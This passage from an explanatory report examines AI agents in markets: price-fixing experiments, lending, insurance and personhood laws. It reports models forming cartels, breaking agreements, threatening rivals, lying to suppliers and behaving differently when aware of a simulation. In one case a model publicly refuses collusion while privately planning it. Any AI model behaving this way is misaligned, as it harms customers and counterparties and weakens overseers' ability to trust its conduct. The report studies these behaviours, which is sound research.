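Some American legislators have chosen the restrictive approach. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have enacted laws against AI personhood, and that bills were pending in other states in June 2026. It criticises the laws for having no expiry date or review procedure. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469*, as introduced, would bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors or managers, and would attribute an AI system's assets to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it.

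That works well while the student is alive, but the bill leaves unclear whether A's money would then go to the student's heirs or to a developer. It also does not address a human manager who has promised to follow an AI's directions, as in Murphy's workaround. A ban on AI ownership would therefore not affect the most plausible long-lived fund, whose legal owner would be a trustee. Crawford's time limits and caps would come closer to solving the problem, because they apply to the fund whether a human or an AI makes its decisions.

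## Do current AI agents form cartels?

Some current AI agents form cartels, at least in simulations. During 2026, several leading language models proposed minimum prices to their competitors, got them to agree and raised their own prices. In some of the same games, other models refused every such proposal. In the latest round, in September 2026, three new models formed no cartel in four games. So whether A, B and C would fix the price of lemonade seems to depend on which models they run on, what their students told them to do and whether they can write to each other.

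Agents can propose a cartel, join one and keep to it, but experiments often count only one of these. If agent A proposes a price of $3 by email and agents B and C accept, all three have colluded explicitly, even if A charges $2.90 the next morning. Tacit collusion is harder to count because it leaves no messages, so researchers have to infer it from prices.

### The first experiments with language models

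In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two GPT-4 sellers set prices for 300 rounds. Each seller could see past prices and its own profits and leave itself notes for the next turn, but it could not contact the other. Prices rose above the competitive level, and how far they rose depended on wording that most principals would consider harmless. All sellers were instructed to seek the highest long-run profit, but prices were higher when they were also told to avoid anything that would undermine profitability than when they were reminded that pricing below the competitor usually sells more.

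The sellers' notes showed concern about starting a price war, which suggests that they deliberately avoided cutting prices rather than overlooking that a cut would be profitable. But both sellers used the same model, so similar reasoning may have helped them arrive at similar prices.

Ryan Lin and his co-authors studied market division, in which each competitor takes one product or area and leaves the rest to others. If A sold only lemonade and B only iced tea, each could charge a monopoly price without discussing prices. In their simulation, language models chose how much of several products to supply and came to dominate different ones without being told to collude. The result is hard to interpret because firms also specialise for innocent reasons, such as one making better lemonade and the other better tea.

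In a 2025 experiment by Kushal Agrawal and colleagues, language models acting as sellers colluded more when they could chat with each other. The sellers took part in an auction where buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a sale happens when the two meet. Those with a chat channel used it to agree on minimum prices. The amount of collusion also varied between models, and it changed when the sellers were under oversight or under pressure from an authority figure.

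A principal's instruction not to collude may not prevent collusion. In the position paper by Riemer, Tosato and colleagues, sellers running on DeepSeek-R1 colluded despite such an instruction. Contrary evidence includes a two-seller test by Keystone, a consultancy that may have clients with an interest in the result. An independent replication would carry more weight.

### Anthropic's pricing game

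In August 2026, Anthropic compared sellers with and without a private channel. It put between three and eight agents in a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product compete on price. Every agent paid the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit.

When the agents could write to one another privately, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on price floors. In the first round, one agent pointed out that they all paid 10 and that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". It also proposed dividing the market, offering to coordinate which agent would cover which niche. Equal costs probably made agreement easier, since no agent could use cheaper supplies to claim a larger share.

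Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents could still see a public board of listings, and they matched each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the evidence is weaker, because all three sellers on the lemonade street would also charge the same price, $1, under perfect competition. Matching prices show that the sellers are watching one another or reasoning alike. They count as collusion only if they are also high, and Anthropic does not report how far the matched prices were above 10. It also does not name the model or say how many games it ran.

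Correlated behaviour is a serious alternative explanation for apparent collusion. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents running on the same model gave a branch of a software project exactly the same name. Such similarity can also break a cartel. When Anthropic had agents talk to each other and play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards. If A, B and C run on one model, each may decide on the same slow day that cutting its price to $2.90 would attract every customer on the street. All three would then cut their prices, and none would get the extra customers it expected.

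Researchers could separate the two explanations by forcing one seller to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did. If the others don't respond, their prices probably matched because the sellers make decisions in similar ways. Using models from different developers would also help. The test would be especially useful with eight sellers, since silent collusion has usually been weaker in large groups.

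### Vending machines on the same street

The most detailed evidence comes from Andon Labs, the company that ran the office shop with Anthropic. In its single-player test, *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them, sets prices and deals with complaints. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money, so they could form an explicit cartel.

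A single run simulates a year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens, according to TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that a run costs $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $476 with Claude Opus 5.5. The length and cost of these runs help explain why most results come from only a handful of games.

| Round in 2026 | Models | Arena games | Collusion |
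|---|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | – | Opus 4.6 recruited all three rivals |
| May | Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | – | Opus 4.8 joined cartels, but less often than earlier Claude models |
| June | Fable 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 5 | Only Fable 5 proposed cartels, and GPT-5.5 never accepted |
| July | Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | 6 | Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in every game |
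| September | Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | 4 | None |

According to Claude World, a fan site that summarises Andon Labs' February post, Opus 4.6 persuaded its rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the model wrote "My pricing coordination worked!" when the price of water went up. The four models came from three developers, so an explicit cartel does not require identical sellers. But Opus 4.6 also took advantage of its competitors by steering them towards expensive suppliers and selling chocolate at a considerable markup to those that badly needed stock.

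Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 fixed prices and divided markets, though less often than its predecessors. In one case it considered whether a rival might report it, decided that the simulation allowed price coordination, agreed to the deal and raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%. It later noted that "the collusion held perfectly". It often threatened a price war against agents that undercut the agreed price. It told one rival that it and a partner had far larger reserves and that the rival would run out of money first. These threats can be read directly in its messages, whereas Calvano and colleagues had to infer punishment from price movements.

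In June, Claude Fable 5 played five games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 proposed every cartel, that Opus 4.8 accepted invitations and that GPT-5.5 never did. Because five games is a small sample, Andon Labs also ran other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this wide in either direction would still appear by chance about 10% of the time.

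Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and the share of those emails that concerned coordination was more than twice as high. This implies at least twelve times as many coordination emails, although cartels formed in a little over twice as many runs. Sociability therefore explains some of the difference, though Andon Labs does not think it explains all of it.

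Some of Fable 5's behaviour falls between explicit and tacit collusion. NeuronFeed, a site that summarises AI news, reports that Fable 5 refused a cartel invitation by email while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. An investigator who read only the emails would see the refusal but not the plan. Matching a rival's price is also ordinary business, and it can help customers if that price is low.

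### The July round

The July round is the most widely reported, and some reports mix up its results. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) gives $11,182 as Opus 5's score in the competitive game, but that is its average over five single-player runs, in which it had no competitors to collude with. TechFeed reports final Arena balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

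In the set-up Inc. Russia describes, the three machines stood close together on a busy tourist street in San Francisco. The agents knew they were writing to other AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which. They could complain to a simulated management, which acknowledged every report but never acted on any.

Sol made the first proposal, which was that nobody sell drinks below $2.15 a bottle. All three were buying them at $1.50. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to the TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes on his blog. Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight and that it also cut its price to $2.14 the following day. Sol then complained to management and demanded that Opus 5 be fined or disqualified, although Sol had broken the agreement first.

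Opus 5 tried to divide the market by product and to agree on minimum prices, while planning to undercut its partners on the most profitable items. It also tried to control its rivals through their supplies, much as Fable 5 had earlier planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer. Opus 5 offered rivals wholesale discounts if they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened those that refused with a price war. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, and later proposed price floors anyway.

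Across the six games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with rivals, Sol broke 2 and Kimi K3 broke 1. These counts don't show which model was the least reliable partner, because they leave out how many agreements each model made.

Sol won this round despite paying customers $655 in refunds, compared with Opus 5's $8.54. GPT-5.5 had also finished ahead of Fable 5 in June without joining a cartel. Collusion was evidently not necessary to win, although winning margins don't measure how much a cartel added to any agent's profit.

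### A one-cent betrayal

The $2.14 price saved customers only one cent and was still far above each machine's cost of $1.50, so it seems to be weak evidence that agent cartels are fragile.

Sol had little to fear from the other two machines matching its price. Suppose the three machines sell 90 bottles a day between them and customers always choose the cheapest. At $2.15, each machine sells 30 bottles and earns $19.50. By charging $2.14, Sol sells all 90 and earns $57.60, a gain of $38.10. If the other two match its price the next day, each machine sells 30 bottles again and earns $19.20, which is 30 cents a day less than under the original agreement. It would take 127 days for that loss to cancel out Sol's first-day gain.

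Matching is therefore a very weak punishment. If the others dropped to $1.50 for two days before returning to $2.15, Sol would lose $39, and undercutting them would no longer be profitable. If the sellers instead kept undercutting each other by a cent, customers would eventually benefit, but at one cut a day the price would take 64 days to fall from $2.14 to $1.50.

The fixed length of the game should have made collusion even harder. No agent can punish a price cut made on the last day of the simulated year, so every agent should undercut that day. That leaves no reason to hold back the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. Perfectly rational agents that care only about their own balance would therefore never start a cartel under these conditions. People in laboratory games often cooperate anyway until the end is near, and the models in the Arena seem similarly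 willing to try. The textbook conditions for collusion are therefore a poor guide to what language models do.

### The September round

In September, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 played four Arena games without colluding. Andon Labs found about thirty occasions when Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion. Four games alone would be weak evidence, because a model that formed cartels a third of the time, as Opus 4.8 did in the other simulations, would have about a 20% chance of forming none in four games. The repeated rejections make it more likely that Opus 5.5 behaves differently from Opus 5.

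The change did not extend to honesty in general, as Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers. In one run it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a previous distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, and Grok 4.7 lied to both suppliers and rivals. A model's refusal to fix prices is therefore weak evidence of how it will treat the other businesses it deals with.

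A low rate of deceptive behaviour does not seem to prevent a model from colluding. According to TechFeed, Anthropic introduced Opus 5 in July as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. The same model proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games.

The choice of rivals may also affect whether a model colludes. Opus 5 played against two models that were willing to make deals, while Opus 5.5 played against two that, like it, formed no cartels. Andon Labs could learn more by putting Opus 5.5 in a game with Opus 5, which would probably invite it to collude many times.

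### Messages and instructions

Explicit collusion seems to depend most on whether agents can communicate. Sellers need a channel to state an agreement, and a single email can also settle which of several possible high prices to charge. In both the Anthropic and auction experiments, agreements appeared soon after sellers could write to each other. Removing the channel prevents this kind of agreement, but prices still stayed above the competitive level without one in the experiments by Fish and her co-authors and by Keppo and colleagues.

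The goal agents are given also affects whether they collude. Models in Vending-Bench are told to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance, a much stronger instruction than most shopkeepers would give an employee. TechRepublic describes the mission in the July round as making more money than the other models. An agent that cares only about finishing first gains nothing from a cartel that raises everybody's profit equally, but it gains a lot by persuading its rivals to charge $2.15 and then charging $2.14. A real business usually wants profit for its own sake, so agents may betray each other more often in the Arena than they would outside a contest, and their cartels may break down sooner.

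The DeepSeek-R1 result suggests that telling an agent not to collude does not reliably prevent collusion. This is partly because a seller can obey a ban on agreements and still match its rivals' prices all year, since the ban does not specify what price to charge. If the student told A to add 50 cents to the cost of each cup and ignore the other stalls, anyone could check whether A had complied. TechRepublic also cites a test of AI managers in which a clear instruction against coercion reduced the worst behaviour of every model. Instructions may therefore work better against behaviour that is visible in a single message, such as a threat, than against tacitly high prices.

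### Training

Developers can also change how a model behaves before any principal gives it instructions. The best-known example is the decline in deceptive behaviour from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. In the newsletter article *Anthropic Deleted Something From Opus 4.8. That Deletion Is the Whole Story*, goelh says that Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 to be better at business tasks and to hold its own against adversarial agents, but removed this training because it had accidentally made the model dishonest. Andon Labs' co-founder says, in a post reproduced by Backlist, that Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 explains why the model did worse than Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench. The co-founder also lists weakness against adversarial agents among the ways Opus 4.8 failed.

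Opus 4.8's business results fit this account. It sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a supposed membership, and it accepted supplier prices about twice as high. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less resistant to malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Training a model to distrust the other side of a deal may also teach it to deceive that side.

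Even so, this was not a controlled experiment. Anthropic may have changed many other things between the two versions, and Opus 4.8 still joined cartels after the removal. Twelve days after publishing its Opus 4.8 results, Andon Labs reported that Fable 5 was proposing cartels again. Opus 5 went further in July, and Opus 5.5 stopped in September. These changes show that collusion is not a fixed trait of language models, or even of one company's models, but we can't tell from them which part of the training is responsible. To find out, a developer would have to train two copies of a model that differed only in the business training and run both many times against the same rivals.

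The reasons models give for refusing also seem to have changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, turned down collusion because it put integrity ahead of short-term gains. When Opus 4.8 refused, it seemed worried about the consequences, writing for example that raising prices together was "probably against the rules". If that stated reason is the real one, Opus 4.8 should collude more once it learns that management never acts on complaints. Andon Labs could test this by having management fine cartel members in half the games.

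### Awareness of the simulation

The models often recognised that they were in a simulation, which makes all of these results harder to apply to real shops. Opus 4.8 reasoned that the simulation's rules permitted price coordination. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment to customers because the customers were part of the simulation. The models may have been playing hard at what they saw as a business game, just as people who are honest at work may bluff at poker.

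Other passages fit that reading less well. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing it as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It also refused when Andon Labs tried to get it to commit insurance fraud, although no real insurer would have lost anything. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5's limits depended more on how easily an action could be detected than on how much harm it would do. A model with such limits would be more likely to engage in tacit collusion than in open fraud, because tacit collusion is hard to detect.

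According to Inc. Russia, Andon Labs' researchers accept that the models knew they were in a simulation and that the results are closer to individual observations than to a firm basis for ranking models. But co-founder Lukas Petersson does not think these limits justify dismissing the results. He argues that people can usually tell a game from real life, whereas nobody has yet shown that current models can do so reliably.

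Awareness of being tested could also make models look better than they are. A model that suspects a safety test may refuse a cartel that it would join in a real market, and its refusals would look the same as those of Opus 5.5. Researchers would learn more by giving the same model two versions of a market, one obviously artificial and one built from a real shop's records and correspondence, and comparing how often it proposes a price floor in each.

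## Can agents lend to, invest in and insure one another?

AI agents can finance one another if the lender holds collateral it can sell or can find the borrower's owner. Lending on an agent's reputation alone is much harder, because an agent that can easily change its identity has little to lose by defaulting. Betrayal also hurts a lender more than a cartel member. When GPT-5.6 Sol broke the $2.15 agreement, its rivals lost a day's sales and could cut their own prices the next day, whereas a lender has already handed over the money by the time the borrower defaults.

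### Five ways to finance an agent

Suppose A needs $1,000 to sell lemonade at a festival, and B has the money.

| Arrangement | How B gets its money back | What B can seize | What stops A from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepayment | A delivers lemonade that B has already bought | Nothing | The hope of more orders |
| Collateralised loan | A repays with interest | An asset that A has deposited | The asset is worth more than the debt |
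| Loan against reputation | A repays with interest | Nothing it can sell | A would lose the value of its record |
| Revenue share | B receives part of every sale | Future takings, if they pass through a shared contract | Customers who pay through that contract |
| Equity | B owns part of the business | Its share of the assets, and perhaps control of the wallet | The business owns the stall and its customer list |

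Prepayment is the simplest form of financing and the easiest to abuse, as when fraudulent wholesalers took thousands of dollars from Claude Opus 4.8. B could protect itself by putting the money in escrow until the lemonade arrives, but then A could not use it to buy lemons.

Agents can lend to borrowers they don't know or trust if the borrowers put up enough collateral. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes lending pools in which borrowers deposit assets worth more than they borrow. Suppose A deposits tokens worth $1,500 and borrows $1,000, and its debt may not exceed 80% of the tokens' value. If the tokens fall below $1,250, another agent can repay some of the debt and take tokens in exchange, which is called liquidation. To avoid this, A has to watch token prices and interest constantly, and add collateral or repay early if it gets close to the limit. Such a loan doesn't help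 a stall that has $200 and no other assets, because it can't borrow more than it deposits.

Borrowers with the same kind of collateral can also harm one another by selling it. *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* (2026) simulates a market in which 15 borrowers running on three small language models all use the same token as collateral. They trade it in a pool that starts with 1,000 tokens and $100,000, and the price falls as they sell. If 14 of them each sold five tokens to reduce their debts, the price would drop from $100 to about $87. If the fifteenth had owed 55% of its collateral's value before the sales, it would then owe 63%, even though its debt hadn't changed.

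Xu proposes that agents without assets borrow by staking "reputation capital" instead of a deposit. This is a score built from completed work, and it falls if they default. If A defaulted, B could ruin A's score but could not spend it to recover its own $1,000.

Equity also raises a legal problem. Gong notes that before a software agent could be a counterparty in traditional finance, it would have to open an account, pass identity checks and satisfy rules on liability. B's principal would therefore have to buy shares in the company that operates A. Blockchains let agents skip these steps, so Gong expects experiments to start there, but a share that exists only in code gives B no claim on the actual stall.

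### A loan that nobody will make

Suppose the festival pays $1,300 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. If B has no other costs, it breaks even when

0.8 × repayment = $1,000, so repayment = $1,250

That is 25% interest. A keeps $50 if the festival goes well, or $40 on average, so the loan is worth making.

Suppose one borrower in ten takes the money and comes back under a new identity. The chance of repayment falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so B must be promised $1,000 / 0.72, or about $1,389, to break even. The festival never pays that much. Even if borrowers promised B everything they earned, B would get back only $936 on average for each $1,000 it lent. B refuses to lend, so the nine honest borrowers lose a profitable job. The loan stops being worthwhile once more than one borrower in 26 disappears.

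A borrower can also hurt the lender without disappearing. Once A owes $1,250, it might prefer a riskier event that pays $2,000 half the time and nothing otherwise. Average takings fall from $1,040 to $1,000, but A's average profit rises from $40 to $375 because B bears most of the loss when the event fails. B gets back only $625 on average.

A revenue share removes this temptation. If B takes about 96% of A's revenue, B breaks even on the festival, and A keeps slightly more by choosing the festival than the riskier event. But A would have a reason to hide revenue, because it would keep less than four cents of each dollar it reported and all of any dollar it diverted to another wallet. Equity has the same weakness, except that a shareholder with enough votes could replace A's model or instructions.

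Reputation could make A repay if losing its record would cost it enough profit. Running off with $1,000 earns A as much as 25 average festivals. With a discount factor δ of 0.98 from one job to the next, A does better by repaying only if starting again would cost it the profit from at least 35 jobs, including this one. If A can open a new wallet and borrow again after five jobs, the lost profit is far too small to deter it.

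### When a good reputation makes theft more attractive

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an agent entrusted with its customers' money. The agent's record has an average score and a maturity, which measures how much evidence supports the score. A higher score and greater maturity both attract business. In each period the agent can either serve its customers honestly, earning a fee and choosing how much to spend on quality, or steal part of their money and continue with a worse record.

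A better reputation increases the value of both choices. Write f for the fee on each dollar of business and θ for the fraction of that dollar the agent could steal. If the record changes very slowly, an honest agent earns f now and in every later period, which is worth f/(1 − δ) in total. A thief gets θ once. Ignoring the cost of a stake, a better reputation therefore makes theft more tempting if

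θ > f/(1 − δ)

Gatta and colleagues use a fee of 6% and assume that a thief can take 70%. With a δ of 0.95, each extra dollar of regular business is worth $1.20 to an honest agent and 70 cents to a thief, so a better reputation encourages honesty. With a δ of 0.9, the value to an honest agent falls to 60 cents, so more business makes theft more tempting. Their formula and their figures for the cost of starting again imply that such an agent stays honest until its business reaches about 45% of the maximum and then steals. A lender that saw only the agent's early record would have good reason to raise its credit limit.

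The model also compares two consequences of theft. The agent either keeps its old identity with a lower score or has to start again with almost no record. The forced fresh start deters theft more, because an agent that keeps its old identity also keeps a long history that attracts customers. But a fresh start deters theft only if rebuilding a record takes a long time. The festival loan fails because an agent can easily get a new identity and quickly rebuild its record.

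Lenders can make a reputation slower to rebuild by offering newcomers only small loans. Because of the thieves, honest newcomers then also have to spend a long time on small jobs. Gatta and colleagues test their equations with numerical simulations rather than data on real agents, so they identify when reputation could fail but not how often it does.

### Stakes, sponsors and underwriters

A stake is a deposit that an agent loses if it cheats. In the festival example, suppose borrowers forfeit their deposits only if they run off. At a repayment of $1,300, B is $64 short on the average loan. Since one borrower in ten disappears, each would have to deposit $640 to cover the shortfall. Honest borrowers would earn nothing at that repayment, so B would have to lower it and require an even larger deposit. The deposit would deter some thieves, but a stall with $640 to spare doesn't need to borrow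 the full $1,000.

Stakes look more useful in Gatta and colleagues' model, where an agent can keep earning from the same reputation. In the case with a δ of 0.9, if locking up a stake costs the agent 3% of it each period, their formula gives a stake of about 14% of the business as enough to make a better reputation encourage honesty again. But honest agents pay the 3% too. If the cost were more than 1 − δ of the stake each period (10% in this case), requiring a larger stake could make theft more tempting for agents with a lot of business, although under the model's assumptions it would not turn an honest agent into a thief.

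Stakes can also lower service quality. Gatta and colleagues find that agents that always stay honest put less effort into the service when the stake is higher, because a higher stake makes future business less profitable. They suggest keeping the stake just large enough to prevent theft and paying interest on it.

A lender can rely on someone who knows the borrower instead of asking for a deposit. *zLend* (2026) describes how this works in the lending protocol Goldfinch, where backers investigate a borrower by conventional means and put in money that takes the first losses, while a larger group of passive lenders bears any further losses.

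*Unsecured Lending via Delegated Underwriting* (Estevez, 2026) extends the idea to borrowers whose real identities nobody knows. Sponsors pass on part of their own credit limit to the borrowers they vouch for. If a borrower defaults, it first loses any credit it earned by repaying earlier loans. Then its sponsor's limit shrinks, followed by the limit of the sponsor's sponsor. A borrower with $300 of credit from its sponsor gains nothing by opening ten wallets, because they would have to share the $300.

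A borrower can still repay small loans in order to default on a big one. Clawloan, a lending project for agents, advertises limits of $10 to $50 for new borrowers and $100 to $500 after five repayments. Suppose agent A borrows and repays $50 five times at 10% interest. It pays $25 in interest, then borrows $500 and disappears with a gain of $475. Estevez proves that a cap on the growth of earned credit can make this strategy unprofitable. For example, if A's limit could rise by no more than the $25 it had paid in interest, A would gain no more than if it had defaulted on its first loan. But its limit would take years to reach $1,000.

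*AgentValve* applies a similar principle to payments. A reputation score alone does not limit how much a buyer can lose, so the system limits the total amount that honest agents will risk on a group of connected accounts. An attacker cannot raise this limit by adding accounts to the group.

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard under which an underwriter accepts the risk of an agent's job in return for a premium. In its example, a user named Andy asks an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars and puts the agent's $2 fee in escrow. An underwriter charges Andy a premium of 20 cents and asks the agent for $1 in collateral. The agent then receives the $10, and an evaluator later checks the bank receipt. If the agent has done the job, it gets its fee and collateral back. If it has failed in a way the policy covers, Andy gets the fee back and can claim his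 loss up to a limit, and the agent may lose its collateral. If Andy declines the premium or the agent refuses to post collateral, the job can go ahead only if Andy agrees to bear the whole risk.

The $1 would not stop a dishonest agent, which would give up $3 in fee and collateral to keep $10. Andy's protection comes from the underwriter. If the policy covers the full $10, the underwriter at least breaks even if no more than one job in 45 ends in a claim. It therefore needs a good estimate of how often agents fail, and the standard deliberately leaves pricing to each underwriter. Past failures may be a poor guide if thousands of agents run on the same model and someone discovers a new way to trick it.

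Insurance alone would not make the festival loan viable either. Covering B against borrowers who run off with the money would cost $100 a loan on average, while the festival creates only $40 of value. An underwriter would have to be better than B at spotting thieves. If it could reduce them from one in ten to one in 50, each $1,000 lent would bring in about $1,019 at most, leaving $19 to pay for the checks and give A a profit.

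### Sharing losses

Agents can also insure one another without an underwriter. Suppose A and B each hold $500, and each faces a 10% chance of losing $1,000 this month. Alone, each has a 10% chance of ruin. If they pool their money, they can cover one loss, so they are ruined only if both are hit. If the losses are independent, the chance that both are hit is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

Pooling doesn't reduce the risk of ruin if members always suffer losses together. If A and B run on the same model and the same scam fools both, the chance of ruin stays at 10%. If their losses coincide only sometimes, the chance is 10% multiplied by the chance that B is hit when A is. Adding members also helps only if their losses don't always coincide. Ten agents with $500 each could cover five losses, and the chance of six or more is about 0.015% if the losses are independent, but still 10% if the same event hits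 all ten. A mutual-aid group should therefore look for members that use different models, suppliers and tools.

Even when losses are independent, pooling lowers the average amount each member has at the end of the month from $450 to $405, because an agent that goes broke alone leaves half of its loss for someone else to bear. In the pool, there is an 18% chance that exactly one agent is hit, in which case both survive but neither has any money left. Joining therefore benefits a self-interested agent only if staying in business is worth more than $500 to it, so an agent that expects to close next week has no reason to join.

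Having joined, a member also has to keep paying when someone else needs help. Suppose ice costs the helper $10 and saves a stall with a broken cooler $30, and that each of two stalls needs ice on 10% of days, never on the same day. Membership is worth 0.1 × $30 − 0.1 × $10, or $2 a day to each. If refusing once ends the arrangement for good, A does better by giving ice when

$10 ≤ δ × $2 / (1 − δ)

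This requires δ to be at least 5/6, or about 0.83. If a stall can refuse to help, change its name and rejoin, the threat no longer gives it a reason to help.

The stalls also need to face similar risks. If A bought a better cooler that failed on only 2% of days, A would receive an average of 60 cents a day in help and give $1, so it would leave. A could stay if B paid it 40 cents a day or more, but B would want proof that A's cooler was as reliable as A claimed. Human insurers have the same problem when their safest customers leave.

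Fibor appears to be the project closest to mutual aid. Its maker describes it on Product Hunt as a kind of cooperative bank. Agents and humans deposit savings into a pool that lends to agents. For now, a human guardian controls each agent's account, although the code includes a function that would permanently transfer control to the agent. Fibor runs on a test network, where the tokens have no real value.

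Fibor's maker asks whether the bank should permanently expel an agent after its first default. That would deter thieves if they couldn't return under another name, but it would also expel honest borrowers for bad luck, and the group would then no longer be providing mutual aid. One festival in five fails through bad luck, so an honest agent that borrows to fund festivals would be expelled after five loans on average.

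### Do language models share?

The first experiments on sharing used games much simpler than lending. In 2024 Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had five language-model agents fish from a lake with 100 tons of fish. The fish left after each month's catch doubled, up to a limit of 100 tons, so the group could take 50 tons a month indefinitely. Similar games used a pasture and a polluted river. Even the best of the 15 models tested made the resource last the full year in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents overused it more when they could not talk to one another, and did better when a prompt asked them to consider what would happen if everyone did the same.

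Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tested reciprocity the same year with a donor game. An agent could give some of its resources to another, which received twice the amount. Agents never met the same partner twice, but they could see how a partner had treated others. After each generation, the most successful agents survived and new ones learned from their strategies. Groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous over ten generations, while groups running on GPT-4o did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did better when agents could spend resources to punish one another, an option the other models failed to use well.

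Later experiments suggest that better reasoning does not necessarily lead to more sharing. In 2025 Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado gave models a choice between keeping their points and putting them in a common pool, which was doubled and divided equally. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time, while o1, a model trained to reason at length, contributed 20% of the time. In another 2025 study, David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents choose between groups with and without punishment. The o1 models again struggled to cooperate, while some ordinary models cooperated consistently.

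The 2026 tests were not much more encouraging. Anthropic's agents flooded their shared job queue, and in Vending-Bench Arena, Claude Opus 4.6 overcharged rivals that badly needed stock. But that benchmark is a contest, and agents with separate businesses in different towns might treat one another better.

None of these games tests the main obstacle to lending. Agents in the donor game could not change their names, and nobody could buy them a good record. Researchers could add both options, vary the price of a new identity and see at what price agents stop giving. They could also replace the gift with a loan and let the borrower decide, once its job succeeds, whether to repay.

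### Loans and payments so far

In 2026 the US company Bank of Bots announced what it calls the world's first loan to an AI agent. FF News' *Bank of Bots Emerges from Stealth to Launch the First Financial Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the agent applied for the loan, signed the agreement with its own cryptographic key and received stablecoins in its own wallet. The agent's human operator passed an identity check. The company says it based its decision to lend partly on the agent's past blockchain activity.

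The Paypers' *Bank of Bots emerges from stealth with financial infrastructure for AI agents* gives much the same account. Neither outlet reports the size of the loan, the interest rate or who owes the money if the agent defaults, and both describe repayment as still to come. If the operator is liable, this is close to an ordinary loan to a person whose software handles the paperwork. The announcement is evidence that an agent can sign for and receive a loan, but not that lending to agents is profitable.

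Bank of Bots' credit score uses an agent's transaction volume, the variety of its trading partners, the age of its account and its repayment history. *zLend* also assesses borrowers from past cash flow, including the largest fall in their balance, and cites research in which people's phone use and online behaviour predicted whether they would repay. Agents can fake such evidence much more easily than people can, since an agent's owner could create both the transaction volume and the trading partners. Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing all the x402 payments they counted on Base would cost about $355,583 in network fees, which the intermediaries pay.

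Public reputation registries are no safer as a basis for credit. Xiong and colleagues found that only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent a payment of the kind x402 uses. When they removed ratings from suspicious wallets, 87% of the rated agents on Base had no ratings left. Rivals can also destroy a good record, because the registry accepts almost any number as a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single extreme rating could bring that average down to zero. Using the median instead of the average would prevent this, but someone with enough wallets could still outvote honest reviewers.

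Other lending projects are at an earlier stage. ETHGlobal's *creditmesh* describes a prototype on a test network in which agents lend to one another without human oversight. The prototype sets interest rates and loan sizes using a trust score from 0 to 100, which again depends on wallet age, balance and transaction history.

Agents' payments total more than their loans, but the headline figures should be read with caution. The OECD's *AI Agents Conduct $73 Million in Autonomous Crypto Payments* (2026) records press coverage of the $73 million total and classifies the payments as a possible future hazard, partly because the economy could suffer if the dominant stablecoin failed. Ling and colleagues estimated $44.1 million on the Base blockchain, or about $53 million including Solana, where their method was less exact. The $53 million and $73 million totals may cover different periods and systems.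 On Base, at least 54% of the value came from wallets paying themselves or from money moving in closed loops.

Individual agents receive very little money. Among registered agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the mean amount received was $16.74 and the median was 70 cents. The $1,000 festival loan would be about 1,400 times that median.

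## Do agents stay loyal to the goals they were given?

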